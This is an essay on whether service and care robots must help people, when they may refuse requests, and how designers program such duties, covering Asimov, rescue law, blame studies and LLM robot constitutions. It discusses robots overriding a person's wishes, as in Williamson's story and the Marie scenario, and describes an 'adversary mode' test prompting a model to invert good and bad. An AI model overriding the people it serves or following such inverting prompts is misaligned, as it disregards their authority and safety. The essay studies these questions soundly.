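# Service robots and the duty to help: assistance, refusal and respect for the person helped

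## Service robots, requests for help and two kinds of refusal

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production. Examples include self-navigating vacuum cleaners, robotic wheelchairs, hospital delivery carts and, more recently, humanoid robots that companies want to place in private kitchens. In homes and in care settings such as nursing homes, these robots fetch things, give reminders, and lift, guide and monitor people. The people they serve are often old, ill or disabled, and some depend on the help. This raises moral questions about when such a robot must help, when a person may send it away, and whether it may ever refuse what the person asks.

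ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". Its 2012 vocabulary also excluded industrial automation. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, notes in its annual market survey, *World Robotics* (2025), that ISO has since dropped that exclusion. The federation still sorts robots by what people use them for. It defines a consumer robot as one that a layperson can set up and run safely without training. One group of consumer robots, "care at home", covers robotic walkers, machines that help someone eat, and wheelchair-mounted arms, whether in a private house or a retirement home. The group includes even manually operated machines, because care may require a robot with limited autonomy, or people may prefer one.

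In engineering, "autonomy" means a machine's ability to do its task using its own sensing, without human intervention, while in ethics it means a person's authority over their own life. The machine's ability is better called "automation", so that "autonomy" refers only to the person's authority.

### Home robots in late 2026

Households can already order a humanoid robot. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced NEO on behalf of its maker, the Californian company 1X, at a price of $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. They say NEO can open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from its first day in a home. For a chore it does not know, the owner books a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who steers the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. 1X advertises that NEO "works autonomously by default", but offers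 early buyers only "foundational autonomy".

Journalists have been more sober. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO around the time of the launch, it performed none of its tasks by itself, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press trial under remote control, the robot took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Fortune (2026) also mentioned the falls and the amount of human help.

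In January 2026, 1X presented a new AI model and showed NEO ironing a shirt and scrubbing a plate, although the model had to compute for twelve seconds to plan five seconds of movement. At the end of April, the company started production in Hayward, California. SMARTmania reports that the first units went to 1X employees and that some American customers should get theirs before the year ends. The news site OODA Loop noted in 2026 that 1X had not specified which functions would work without a human at launch.

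Figure, another Californian company, published results on 17 September 2026 from trials in 30 homes that were new to its robots. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a similar model that had not first been trained on Figure's dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures and have not been peer reviewed. The robot is not on sale to consumers, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. Although 56% is a large improvement on 9%, it is still a poor success rate for a machine on which a frail person relies.

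Robots in care have mostly done narrower work. Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, describes SARA, a robot available in the Netherlands that lets nursing home residents video call relatives, and Pepper, which took over some monitoring from staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. Li also quotes a caregiver in Suzhou, China, whose nursing home tried a toileting robot. Residents had to lie still in one position, the machine rubbed their skin, and staff went back to doing the job themselves. According to a summary in Market Business News, a 2025 review of 41 studies on robots for older people found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety.

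Makers also rule some tasks out. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has said that NEO cannot pick up things that are overly heavy, hot or sharp, and 1X blocks cooking at first. So it is fair to ask such a robot for a glass of water, but probably not for a cup of tea. After a fall, it would more likely help by telephoning someone than by lifting the person. 1X says NEO can carry 55 pounds and lift 154 pounds, but makes no claim about lifting people.

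### What "the robot's obligation" means

An assistance duty, as used here, is a requirement, set by designers or deployers, that a robot help when stated conditions hold. A designer writes or trains the requirement into the robot, and a company, care home or family then puts the robot into someone's house with that requirement switched on. These people are responsible for what follows. Saying that the robot "must" help, or that it has an obligation, is shorthand and does not imply that the machine itself owes anybody anything. Examples of assistance duties are "If the person asks for a drink, bring it" and "If someone lies on the floor and does not get up, call a neighbour." The second applies even if nobody asks for help.

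Saying that a robot refuses is also shorthand. In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot may "decide" (their quotation marks) to refuse a task. One of their focus groups discussed whether the robot should be "programmed to refuse", which is more exact. Every such refusal follows from a refusal rule, a rule that specifies which requests a robot may or must decline, and on what grounds. NEO already has simple refusal rules. 1X wrote the one against cooking, and the owner can add others by marking a bedroom or bathroom as off limits. SMARTmania points out that the robot will then not clean that bathroom either.

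A robot refuses, as the term is used here, when it understands a request but does not carry it out, which differs from trying and failing. The 44% of trials that Figure's robots left incomplete were failures, because the robots attempted the tasks and no rule required them to leave them unfinished. To a person waiting for water, a refusal and a failure can look the same, and someone who cannot tell them apart cannot know whether to repeat the request, rephrase it or complain.

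Remote operation complicates this. If a 1X employee steering NEO declines a request for water, a person has refused, and the ordinary ethics of care work applies to that employee directly. The questions are harder when nobody is operating the robot and only the rule determines its response.

### Two refusals

"Refusal" can mean that a robot declines a request for help or that a person turns down a robot's help. In the first case, someone sitting in an armchair asks for a glass of water, and the robot understands but does not bring it. In the second, someone has fallen and is lying on the floor, and says "leave me alone" when the robot approaches to help.

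A robot could handle both cases by doing whatever the person says. It would bring the water and leave the fallen person alone. Many of the people such robots would serve want roughly this. Most of the older participants Bedaf and colleagues consulted held that the user should always stay in control, and one, in France, said "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'".

A duty to help, however, is not the same as obedience. A robot whose duty to help is strong enough to be useful after a fall may also press help on someone who has just sent it away. If designers also give it a rule for refusing requests, whether to prevent danger or to protect the person's own health, it may refuse a drink to someone thirsty in an armchair. Both additions depart from plain obedience by letting the robot override what the person said.

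Both kinds of refusal can occur at once. If the fallen person says "Leave me alone", they are turning down help and also asking the robot to go away. A robot that stays in the room and calls a neighbour helps despite the person's refusal and also declines their request. Whether that is right depends in part on whether the person was fit to decide, and on one's view of paternalism, which is acting against or without a person's will for that person's own good.

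The most important facts to establish first about any such episode are whether the person asked for help and whether the robot gave it. There are four possible combinations.

| Help | Example | Moral worry |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for and given | The person in the armchair asks for water and the robot brings it | Dependence: the person may lose the ability to get it unaided |
| Asked for, not given | The robot understands the request for water and does not bring it | Disrespect, and neglect if the person has no other way to drink |
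| Not asked for, but given | The fallen person says "leave me alone" and the robot calls a neighbour anyway | Intrusion: a machine overrides a person in his or her own home |
| Not asked for, not given | The robot does as the fallen person says and goes away | Abandonment: an injury may get worse while nobody knows of it |

The lower half of the table covers other cases besides the fall. An unconscious person has neither asked for help nor refused it, so the robot's designers have to guess what the person would want. They have much less to guess when someone says "Leave me alone", and a robot that helps anyway needs a better justification than one that helps a person who cannot speak.

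### Autonomy and independence

The worry listed in the table about bringing water to someone who has asked for it rests on a distinction between autonomy and independence. Autonomy is a person's authority over decisions about their own life, and independence is the ability to do daily tasks without help. A man who cannot move his arms or legs may direct every detail of his day through assistants, and so have a great deal of autonomy but very little independence. A physically fit woman living in an institution that sets her mealtimes, bedtime and visitors has a great deal of independence but very little autonomy.

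Writers on care robots often conflate autonomy with independence. Li, drawing on earlier work, takes autonomy to entail that people make their own decisions and carry them out, and the second requirement is already close to independence. Li gives the example of a robot with a walking frame, which enhances its user's autonomy because he or she can now walk without a caregiver. Surely the user first gains independence. The user's autonomy grows as well if he or she decides when and where to walk, but it may not grow at all if the robot's schedule determines both.

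The two agree in that example, but they conflict in a scenario by Bedaf and colleagues, which is a fuller version of the armchair case. Marie is 78 and lives alone. She has ulcers on her leg, which heal better if she moves about, but walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. Her robot, a research machine called Care-O-bot, fetches bottles of water from the kitchen when she asks. Her nurse would rather Marie walked to the kitchen with the robot and let it carry the drink back. Marie stays in her chair but tells the nurse she is moving around more.

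If the robot brings the water each time, it respects Marie's decision, but she walks less. Over months she may lose the strength to reach the kitchen, and with it some of her chance of staying in her own home. If the robot declines, she may keep that strength, but only because a machine has overruled her about a drink of water in her own living room. Bedaf and colleagues discussed the story with 122 people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France: 55 older people, 30 relatives or other informal carers, and 37 care professionals. On the whole, they preferred to put autonomy first. Some of the professionals had seen the drawback of that choice in their own clients, who had come to ask why they should do something themselves when a carer was there to do it.

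The preference deserves weight, though the participants judged a story rather than living with the robot's refusals, and the study recruited older people without cognitive decline. The preference doesn't solve the designer's problem. Marie's autonomy is a reason to fetch the water and her independence is a reason not to, and whoever writes the robot's rule must choose between them in advance. The question is whether people can require a robot to help, allow it to refuse, and still respect the person it serves.

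## Whether a robot must help

Science fiction writers took up the duty to help long before anyone could buy a household robot. Isaac Asimov set out three Laws of Robotics in his story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, and its inaction clause also forbids the robot to stand by while they come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. A robot could obey the ban on injury by doing nothing, but the inaction clause also requires it to help people who would otherwise come to harm. A robot that does nothing while somebody chokes has therefore broken the First Law.

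Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows how the inaction clause can go wrong and why deleting it is a poor repair. Researchers at a space base have to work near gamma radiation for short spells, which do them no harm. The robots rush in to pull them out anyway, and the radiation destroys the robots' brains. The base therefore orders some robots without the clause. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in many of Asimov's stories, objects that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to. Dropping the weight would not count as injuring him, because the robot could still save him, but the altered law would not require it to do so.

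Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in the same year. In the story, robots called humanoids follow a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They come to a small town and do all the housework faultlessly. Then they stop people from driving, take away sharp tools and fit doors that only a humanoid can open. They perform brain surgery on anyone who stays unhappy, which leaves the person content. Sledge, the old man who invented the humanoids, tries to destroy them, fails, and undergoes the operation too. At the end the main character, who used to sell simpler household robots, sits with his hands folded because he may do nothing else. The humanoids follow their directive throughout, without rebelling or breaking down, but it sets no limit on how much they should protect people.

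### The parts of a duty

An assistance duty has four parts: a trigger, a content, a strength and a person to whom designers and deployers owe it.

The trigger is the condition that sets the robot to work. It can be a request, such as "bring me some water", or a need, such as thirst or a missed pill, whether or not the person mentions it. An emergency is a need so serious and urgent that waiting for a request would do harm. The content is what the robot then has to do. For the same fall, it could be anything from asking "are you all right?" to telephoning a neighbour or lifting the person. The strength of the duty determines what it outranks, for instance the robot's other chores, the risk of damage to the robot, or an order to stop.

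Designers can easily overlook whom the duty protects, because the person who pays for a robot is often not the person it helps. If a woman buys a robot for her father and sets it up on her phone, he is still the one with grounds to complain if it doesn't bring him water. Designers also have to decide whether the duty covers his visitors.

Asimov's clause has no limit in any of these parts. Any harm triggers it, it requires whatever prevents the harm, it outranks every order, and it covers every human being. To see how this makes help compulsory, suppose the clause governed Marie's robot in Bedaf and colleagues' scenario, in which Marie is 78 and has an ulcerated leg.

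Marie gets up to walk to the kitchen. She might fall, and a fall is a harm, so the duty already applies. The robot offers its arm and she says no. Her "no" is an order, and orders rank below the clause, so the duty continues. Offering an arm would make a fall less likely if she took it, fetching the water for her would make it less likely still, and keeping her in the chair would nearly rule it out. Since the clause doesn't specify how much safety is enough, the robot has to keep her in the chair. But sitting is bad for her leg, so the robot must also make her exercise, when and how it calculates is safest. Marie is now miserable, and if misery is a harm, the robot must prevent that too. It can either leave her alone, which exposes her to a fall, or make her stop minding, as the humanoids do by surgery.

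Even if the robot counted the loss of freedom as a harm, the clause would not give Marie authority over her own life. The robot might let her walk on most days, but it would be weighing her freedom against the risk to her hip on her behalf. Her decision would be one factor in that calculation, and she would get her way only when the result favoured her.

It is better to stop earlier in the chain. A designer can restrict the trigger to harms that are serious and close at hand, so that a walk to the kitchen doesn't count. The designer can also exclude force from the duty, so that the robot may telephone but not hold anyone down. It is harder to decide whether Marie's "no" should cancel the duty altogether, which depends on what she is refusing and on her state at the time. Programs can implement such limits in several ways, but someone has to choose the limits first, and the duties people have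 towards one another are a natural place to look for them.

### Human duties to rescue

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He argues that he ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes is insignificant compared with the child's death. He derives this from the general principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also gives a weaker version, which excuses anyone who would have to sacrifice anything morally significant. Both versions make the duty depend on what the rescuer would have to give up.

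Singer wanted to show that affluent people must give far more to famine relief. The usual objection is that his principle demands too much of the giver, because there is always another child to save. An equally open-ended duty would not burden a robot, but it would burden the person who receives too much help, as it does Marie.

Legal systems differ on whether people must help strangers. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence not to help in an accident, a common danger or an emergency if help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of the person in the circumstances. What can be expected depends in particular on whether the person could help without considerable danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison.

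Most common-law systems, such as those of England and most American states, impose no general duty to aid. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man had urged a visitor to jump into a deep, water-filled trench and then let him drown. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the man had no legal duty to pull the visitor out. Vermont, one of the exceptions, has imposed a duty to aid since 1967, with a fine of up to $100 for violations.

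The common law imposes a duty to help on some people who are more than strangers. Parents must rescue their children, a person who creates a danger may have to deal with it, and someone who takes on the care of a helpless person cannot simply stop. The carer is the closest human parallel to a care robot. A company sells the robot to watch over a frail man, or a care home sends it round at night in place of a nurse, and he and his family have probably made fewer other arrangements because of it. A robot can't commit an offence, and what a court would demand of the company or the home would depend on the contract and on product law. Morally, though, the people who put the robot there have taken on some responsibility for him, and they cannot excuse themselves by saying that a stranger would have had no duty to help.

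| Duty | Trigger | Content | Strength | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's inaction clause | Any harm | Whatever prevents the harm | Outranks orders and the robot's survival | Every human being |
| Singer's principle | Something bad that one can prevent | Preventing it | Gives way only to a comparable sacrifice | Anyone, near or far |
| German Criminal Code, section 323c | Accident, common danger or emergency | Necessary help that one can reasonably expect | Gives way to considerable danger and to other important duties | Anyone in the emergency |
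| Common-law duty of a carer | The needs of the person in care | Reasonable care | Gives way where more would be unreasonable | The person in care |
| A robot's fall rule | Someone lies on the floor and does not get up | Calling a neighbour | For the designer to decide | The resident, and perhaps visitors |

### The argument that help costs a robot nothing

Singer's principle and the German statute both excuse a rescuer who would have to give up too much. A robot seems to have nothing to give up, which suggests an argument that its duty is stronger than any human's:

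1. Anyone who can prevent serious harm to another at little cost to themselves must do so.
2. Only the cost to the helper, such as danger, exhaustion or lost time, excuses someone from this duty.
3. Helping costs a robot nothing, because it has no welfare to lose.
4. Therefore nothing excuses a robot, and it must help even where a human would be free not to.

A person may refuse to help when the danger or strain would be too great. A neighbour may stay out of a smoke-filled flat, and a nurse at the end of a double shift may refuse a third shift. These reasons don't seem to apply to a robot that has no welfare. It would be strange to program such a robot to stay out of the smoke for its own sake, and being called for the fifth time at four in the morning doesn't matter to it. The claim that a robot has no welfare seems safe for the household machines now on sale, though anyone who thinks future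 machines could have interests of their own would reject it for those machines.

Even when a robot loses nothing by helping, people bear the burdens of the duty they set for it. The owner of a NEO that goes into the smoke may lose a $20,000 machine. If the robot needs a remote operator for an unfamiliar task, the help takes up an employee's time and sends pictures of the home and any visitors to a stranger. A heavy robot hurrying to one person may knock over another. A care home's only robot can't bring someone a drink while it is sitting with a resident who wants company.

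Even telephoning for help has drawbacks. Suppose that a robot calls a neighbour whenever someone appears to have fallen, and that it mistakes ordinary lying down for a fall one time in 200. A person who lies down three times a day does so about 1,100 times a year, so the neighbour will get five or six needless calls a year. If the person really falls once a year, most of the calls are false alarms, and a neighbour who has learned this may be slow to come after a real fall.

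A helper can also be excused for reasons other than the burden of helping. The German statute excuses people who have other important duties, and a robot can have conflicting duties as easily as a nurse can. More importantly, a person may be free not to help, or even obliged not to, because nobody wants the help. Imagine a neighbour who has a spare key and plenty of free time, and who enjoys washing up. If he let himself in and did your dishes, it would be no burden to him, but you would still be entitled to ask him to leave. When helping is easy, the helper has one less excuse for not helping, but the reason to help still has to come from what the other person needs or wants.

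A little notation makes the mistake easier to see. Let *p* be the amount by which help lowers the chance of some harm, *h* the seriousness of that harm, and *c* the cost to the helper. A simple cost-sensitive duty would then be to help whenever

*p* × *h* > *c*.

For a human rescuer, *c* limits the duty to help, since small risks and small harms aren't worth the trouble. If *c* is zero, the duty applies whenever help would reduce any risk by any amount, as in Asimov's inaction clause. Counting the burdens on owners, bystanders and other users restores a limit, but one unrelated to the person helped. When the robot is fully charged and nobody else needs it, those burdens might be close to zero, and it would put Marie back in her chair despite her objection. A designer could also count what she loses by having help forced on her. That is an improvement, but a large enough risk would still outweigh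 her objection, and anyone who thinks the decision is hers will reply that her refusal shouldn't be weighed against the risk at all.

The remaining argument is narrower, but hard to reject in emergencies. If a person is unconscious on the floor, the need is plain, there is no refusal to respect, and the designer can't excuse a failure to help by saying the robot was tired or frightened. So the duty should be stricter than a passer-by's legal duty, even in Germany. Effort is no burden to a robot, but that does little to settle whether it must help with a glass of water or a walk to the kitchen.

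### Blame for robots that stand by

If people think robots have a stronger duty to help than humans do, they should blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing. Psychologists have tested this mainly with a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A runaway train is about to kill four miners. Depending on the version, a repairman or an advanced repair robot can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants learn what the repairman or robot did, judge whether it was morally wrong, and rate how much blame the repairman or robot deserves, from 0 to 100.

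The first two of these experiments, published in 2015, had 316 participants in all. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle report figures from the second. Fifteen percent of participants thought it wrong of the human to leave the train on its course, and 30% thought it wrong of the robot. Participants blamed the robot more than twice as much as the human for doing so, with average ratings of 29 and 12 out of 100, though 29 is still low. Diverting the train drew more blame, 40 for the robot and 60 for the human.

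Malle and Scheutz found a sharper contrast in three further studies, reported in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* People blamed robots more for inaction than for action, but blamed humans more for action.

Inaction in the mine experiments is unusual because leaving the switch alone spares the miner on the side track. A robot that leaves someone lying on the kitchen floor spares nobody, so people would probably judge it more severely, but the mine experiments cannot confirm this.

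The result also depends on the wording. Scheutz and Malle told 199 online participants that hitting the single miner would slow the train, so that his death became the means of saving the others. Participants' first judgments of the human and the robot no longer differed reliably. Diverting the train was judged wrong by 39% for the human and 33% for the robot, and leaving it on its course by 14% for the human and 18% for the robot. The new text also put more stress on saving lives, so the miner's role may not be the only reason for the change.

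Participants then judged the other kind of agent in the same situation. Among those who had just judged a robot that stood by, 35% condemned a human for the same inaction, compared with 14% of those who judged the human first. Scheutz and Malle speculate that thinking about a passive machine makes people expect more of a human. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Komatsu and colleagues found that neither the kind of agent nor the choice between action and inaction affected judgments of wrongness.

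*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises thirteen more recent studies that Malle and colleagues published in 2025 as suggesting that people apply much the same norms to humans and robots. The distinctive difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for inaction. People apparently make allowances for a human who can't bring himself to pull the lever. This fits the surviving part of the no-cost argument, since a robot has no dread or horror to excuse its inaction.

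In their own experiment, Chen and Xie gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults in August 2025, after registering their main analyses in advance. 73.1% said that a repairman should divert the train and 78.7% said that a robot should, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement fell to 65.3% when the question was whether the company's engineers should program the robot to divert it. Chen and Xie suggest that participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or to giving a machine such a task at all. Every assistance duty is a standing policy that somebody programmed, so designers should expect people to scrutinise it more closely than they would the robot's behaviour alone, at least where helping one person means harming another.

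Blame may also shift between people and machines. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, using stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and in the first two studies it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine. In the third, more blame for one meant less for the other. If the same holds in a care home, a robot with a duty to respond to falls could reduce the blame on the managers who cut the night staff, which would be a bad reason to install one.

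People may not want a robot to force help on someone. In studies that *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reviews, participants accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, although the circumstances and consequences were identical. They did accept both human and machine nurses who disobeyed an order that might violate the patient's autonomy.

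## Three ways to program a duty to help

A designer who has settled the limits of a duty to help still has to program them into the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given a real robot any moral principles, and they called those principles limited. In one, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson programmed a robot to remind patients to take their medicine. In the other, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a robot that keeps other robots from falling into a hole. Since then, designers have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to control robots, and they can give these models rules in plain English.

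### Predicting consequences

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. One robot, A (for Asimov), has to drive to a goal. Another, H, stands in for a human. H drives straight ahead and swerves to avoid obstacles, but it cannot detect the hole in its path, a 60-centimetre square that exists only in software. A camera system tracks both robots and sends A their positions.

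Every half second, a program called the consequence engine goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the current position and heading of A and H.
2. It simulates about 30 moves that A could make next, and what would happen to both robots over the following ten seconds.
3. It scores each outcome for danger to A and for danger to H.
4. It applies a rule that determines which of the moves A may make.

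Computing time limits the number of futures to 30. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than reality, so in half a second it covers 300 simulated seconds, enough for 30 futures of ten seconds each.

If the human will be equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Winfield and colleagues illustrate this rule with four moves and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

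| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

A robot that looked after only itself would turn left or stand still. But the human's score differs between rows, so the rule selects "ahead right", and the robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole. In the arena, A only had to get in H's way, because H then swerved to avoid it. With a single H to rescue, A succeeded in every run.

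Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H, and ran the experiment 33 times. Robot A saved at least one of the two in about 58% of the runs and both in 9%. In the remaining 42%, both went into the hole.

A failed in those runs because it recalculated from scratch every half second. When H and H2 were in equal danger, the scores favoured neither, and A tried to reach both at once. Winfield (2014) describes one such run on his blog as "really great dithering". Many of the successes were luck. If H happened to start slightly earlier or nearer the hole, A detected its danger first and went after it, and sometimes then had time to reach H2 as well.

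A rule such as "finish the rescue you have begun" would probably stop the robot from dithering between H and H2. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between them, because they thought the choice should be made on ethical rather than engineering grounds. But a care home with one robot on the night shift needs a rule, since two residents may well need help at the same time.

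The design has other weaknesses that would matter in a home. The engine assumes that H will keep moving in a straight line at the same speed. This was nearly true of H, and frequent updates corrected small errors, but a person walking towards the stairs usually intends to use them, which the engine would not predict. As written, the rule also makes the robot step in whenever doing so would leave the human even slightly safer, much as Asimov's inaction clause does. The working robot was more restrained because the pull towards H switched on only when the simulation showed imminent danger.

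A later robot used similar forecasts to help a person who had to choose between buttons. When she started towards the wrong one, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one. The same method, with outcomes scored differently, produced a robot that competed with her. Forecasting is therefore not enough for a duty to help, and the designer must also specify whose good the robot should promote and when it should stop. Winfield claimed only that his robot was "minimally ethical", not that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

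### Weighing duties

The Andersons started from an idea of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Each duty binds them unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Ross left the weighing to judgement, but the Andersons wanted a program to learn how to weigh duties from ethicists' verdicts.

The Andersons' first version, MedEthEx (2006), written with Chris Armen, advised health workers and did not control a robot. In its cases, a patient has refused a treatment, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both options on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Scores run from −2, when a duty is seriously violated, to +2, when it is satisfied as fully as possible. Trying again always gets −1 for autonomy. The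 Andersons ruled out −2 because nobody in these cases would force the treatment on the patient. Accepting the refusal gets +2 for autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

In one of the training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him if untreated. He refuses out of an irrational fear of medicines, so his decision is not fully autonomous.

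| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Difference | +4 | +4 | −2 |

The ethicist judged that the worker should try again. The program received four cases with verdicts and searched for a rule that fitted them all. Under the rule it found, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a great benefit. Numerically, the difference in autonomy must be at least −2, and the difference must also be at least 1 for harm or at least 3 for good. The antibiotic case meets these conditions. The Andersons' scoring allows only 18 possible cases, and they report that the rule also gave the answer ethicists agreed on in the other 14.

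Now suppose the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of a long-standing religious belief. The medical facts and the scores for harm and good are the same. But his decision now counts as fully autonomous, so accepting it gets +2 and the difference in autonomy becomes −3. Because of this one-point change, the rule now requires the worker to accept the refusal, although the patient will probably die.

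The reminder robot makes a similar choice repeatedly. A doctor or other overseer enters when a dose is due, how much harm missing it could do and after how many hours, how much good taking it would do, and how soon that benefit would be lost. As the hours pass, the scores for waiting get worse. For example, if a missed dose could do harm of 2 after four hours, and the harm builds up evenly, the harm score for waiting worsens by half a point each hour.

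The Andersons used Nao, a small humanoid robot, for medication reminders. The robot reminds the patient once the principle favours a reminder over waiting. If the patient refuses, the robot can accept this and remind him again later. It notifies the overseer when the likely harm or loss of benefit becomes serious enough. According to the trade site AZoRobotics, the robot does not insist when the risk from a missed dose is low, as it may be with a painkiller.

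Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the method more widely to the behaviour of a robot that looks after older people, both in simulation and on a real machine. The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, including "low battery", "medication reminder time" and "refused medication". It uses them to score six possible actions on seven duties. The table below shows the scores when a medication reminder is due, leaving out three duties on which every action scores 0.

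| Action | Honouring commitments | Staying ready for work | Doing the patient good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. It compares the actions using a principle learned from cases, which here ranks the promised reminder above charging the battery. Adding up each action's scores would not have produced this result, because charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1.

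The design's weak point is its input. MedEthEx relied on a human to judge whether a refusal was fully autonomous, and the two antibiotic cases show how much depends on that judgement. None of the eldercare robot's ten perceptions records whether a refusal is autonomous. "Refused medication" is true whether the patient is frightened, confused, devout or tired of taking pills.

### Written rules for language models

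Winfield's and the Andersons' programs both require someone to decide in advance what the robot can perceive and how to turn it into numbers. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws are in English. English is no longer an obstacle, because designers can put rules into a language model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers, and tell it to follow them. Researchers call such a list of rules a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method for training chatbots with written principles, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022.

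Google DeepMind tried this in its offices. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) sent robots around four buildings for seven months to collect data for training other robots, at times running more than 20 at once. At each stop, one model describes what the robot's camera shows and a language model proposes tasks. The language model then checks each task against the rules and either assigns it to a control program or human operator, or rejects it and identifies the rule it breaks. For example, it rejects putting a new jug in the water cooler because the jug is too heavy.

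The rules begin with a revised version of Asimov's laws. Ahn and colleagues kept the ban on injuring people but removed the clause against allowing harm through inaction, partly because their robots could do so little. They also put self-protection above obedience, because people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robots.

Further rules forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects, electrical devices, objects heavier than a book, or the use of two arms. The last rule requires the robot to follow the human command, if there is one. The list therefore contains several refusal rules and a duty to obey, but no duty to help a person in need.

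Ahn and colleagues tested the rules in five scenes with things the robots should leave alone, such as sharp objects and people. Without the rules, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. Adding the rules to the proposal step raised this to 70%, and using them in the check as well raised it to 83%. In ordinary scenes, the check caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks, and human operators rejected the other 14. Because a model may not follow its instructions, the robots also had a physical stop button and paused if the force on their joints was too high. A person also had to keep them in sight unless a barrier surrounded them.

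Ahn and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, while Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had models write them. They took images of everyday scenes and had a model add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. The model then described good and bad actions for the new scene and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. A merging step combined rules from many scenes and left out those that overlapped or conflicted. Another step, amending, involved finding a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and rewording the rule to cover it. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because a surgeon has to injure the patient. The amended law allows the robot to minimise harm.

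To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, partly from reports of injuries treated in American hospitals. A typical question presents a scene and an instruction and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. The test was also run in an "adversary mode", in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

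| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 83.8% | 72.1% | 77.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' top result of 84.3% is an average over normal and adversary modes. In normal mode, the 128 rules improved on having no constitution by only about four points. Even that comparison is not quite fair, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The rules helped far more in adversary mode. A model can apply a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, without any sense of good and bad.

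However, specific rules make a constitution long. The one with the highest average has almost 298,000 characters, and care home staff would probably not read it all. Another, with 32 rules inspired by science fiction, has only about 12,500 characters and still averaged 82.3%.

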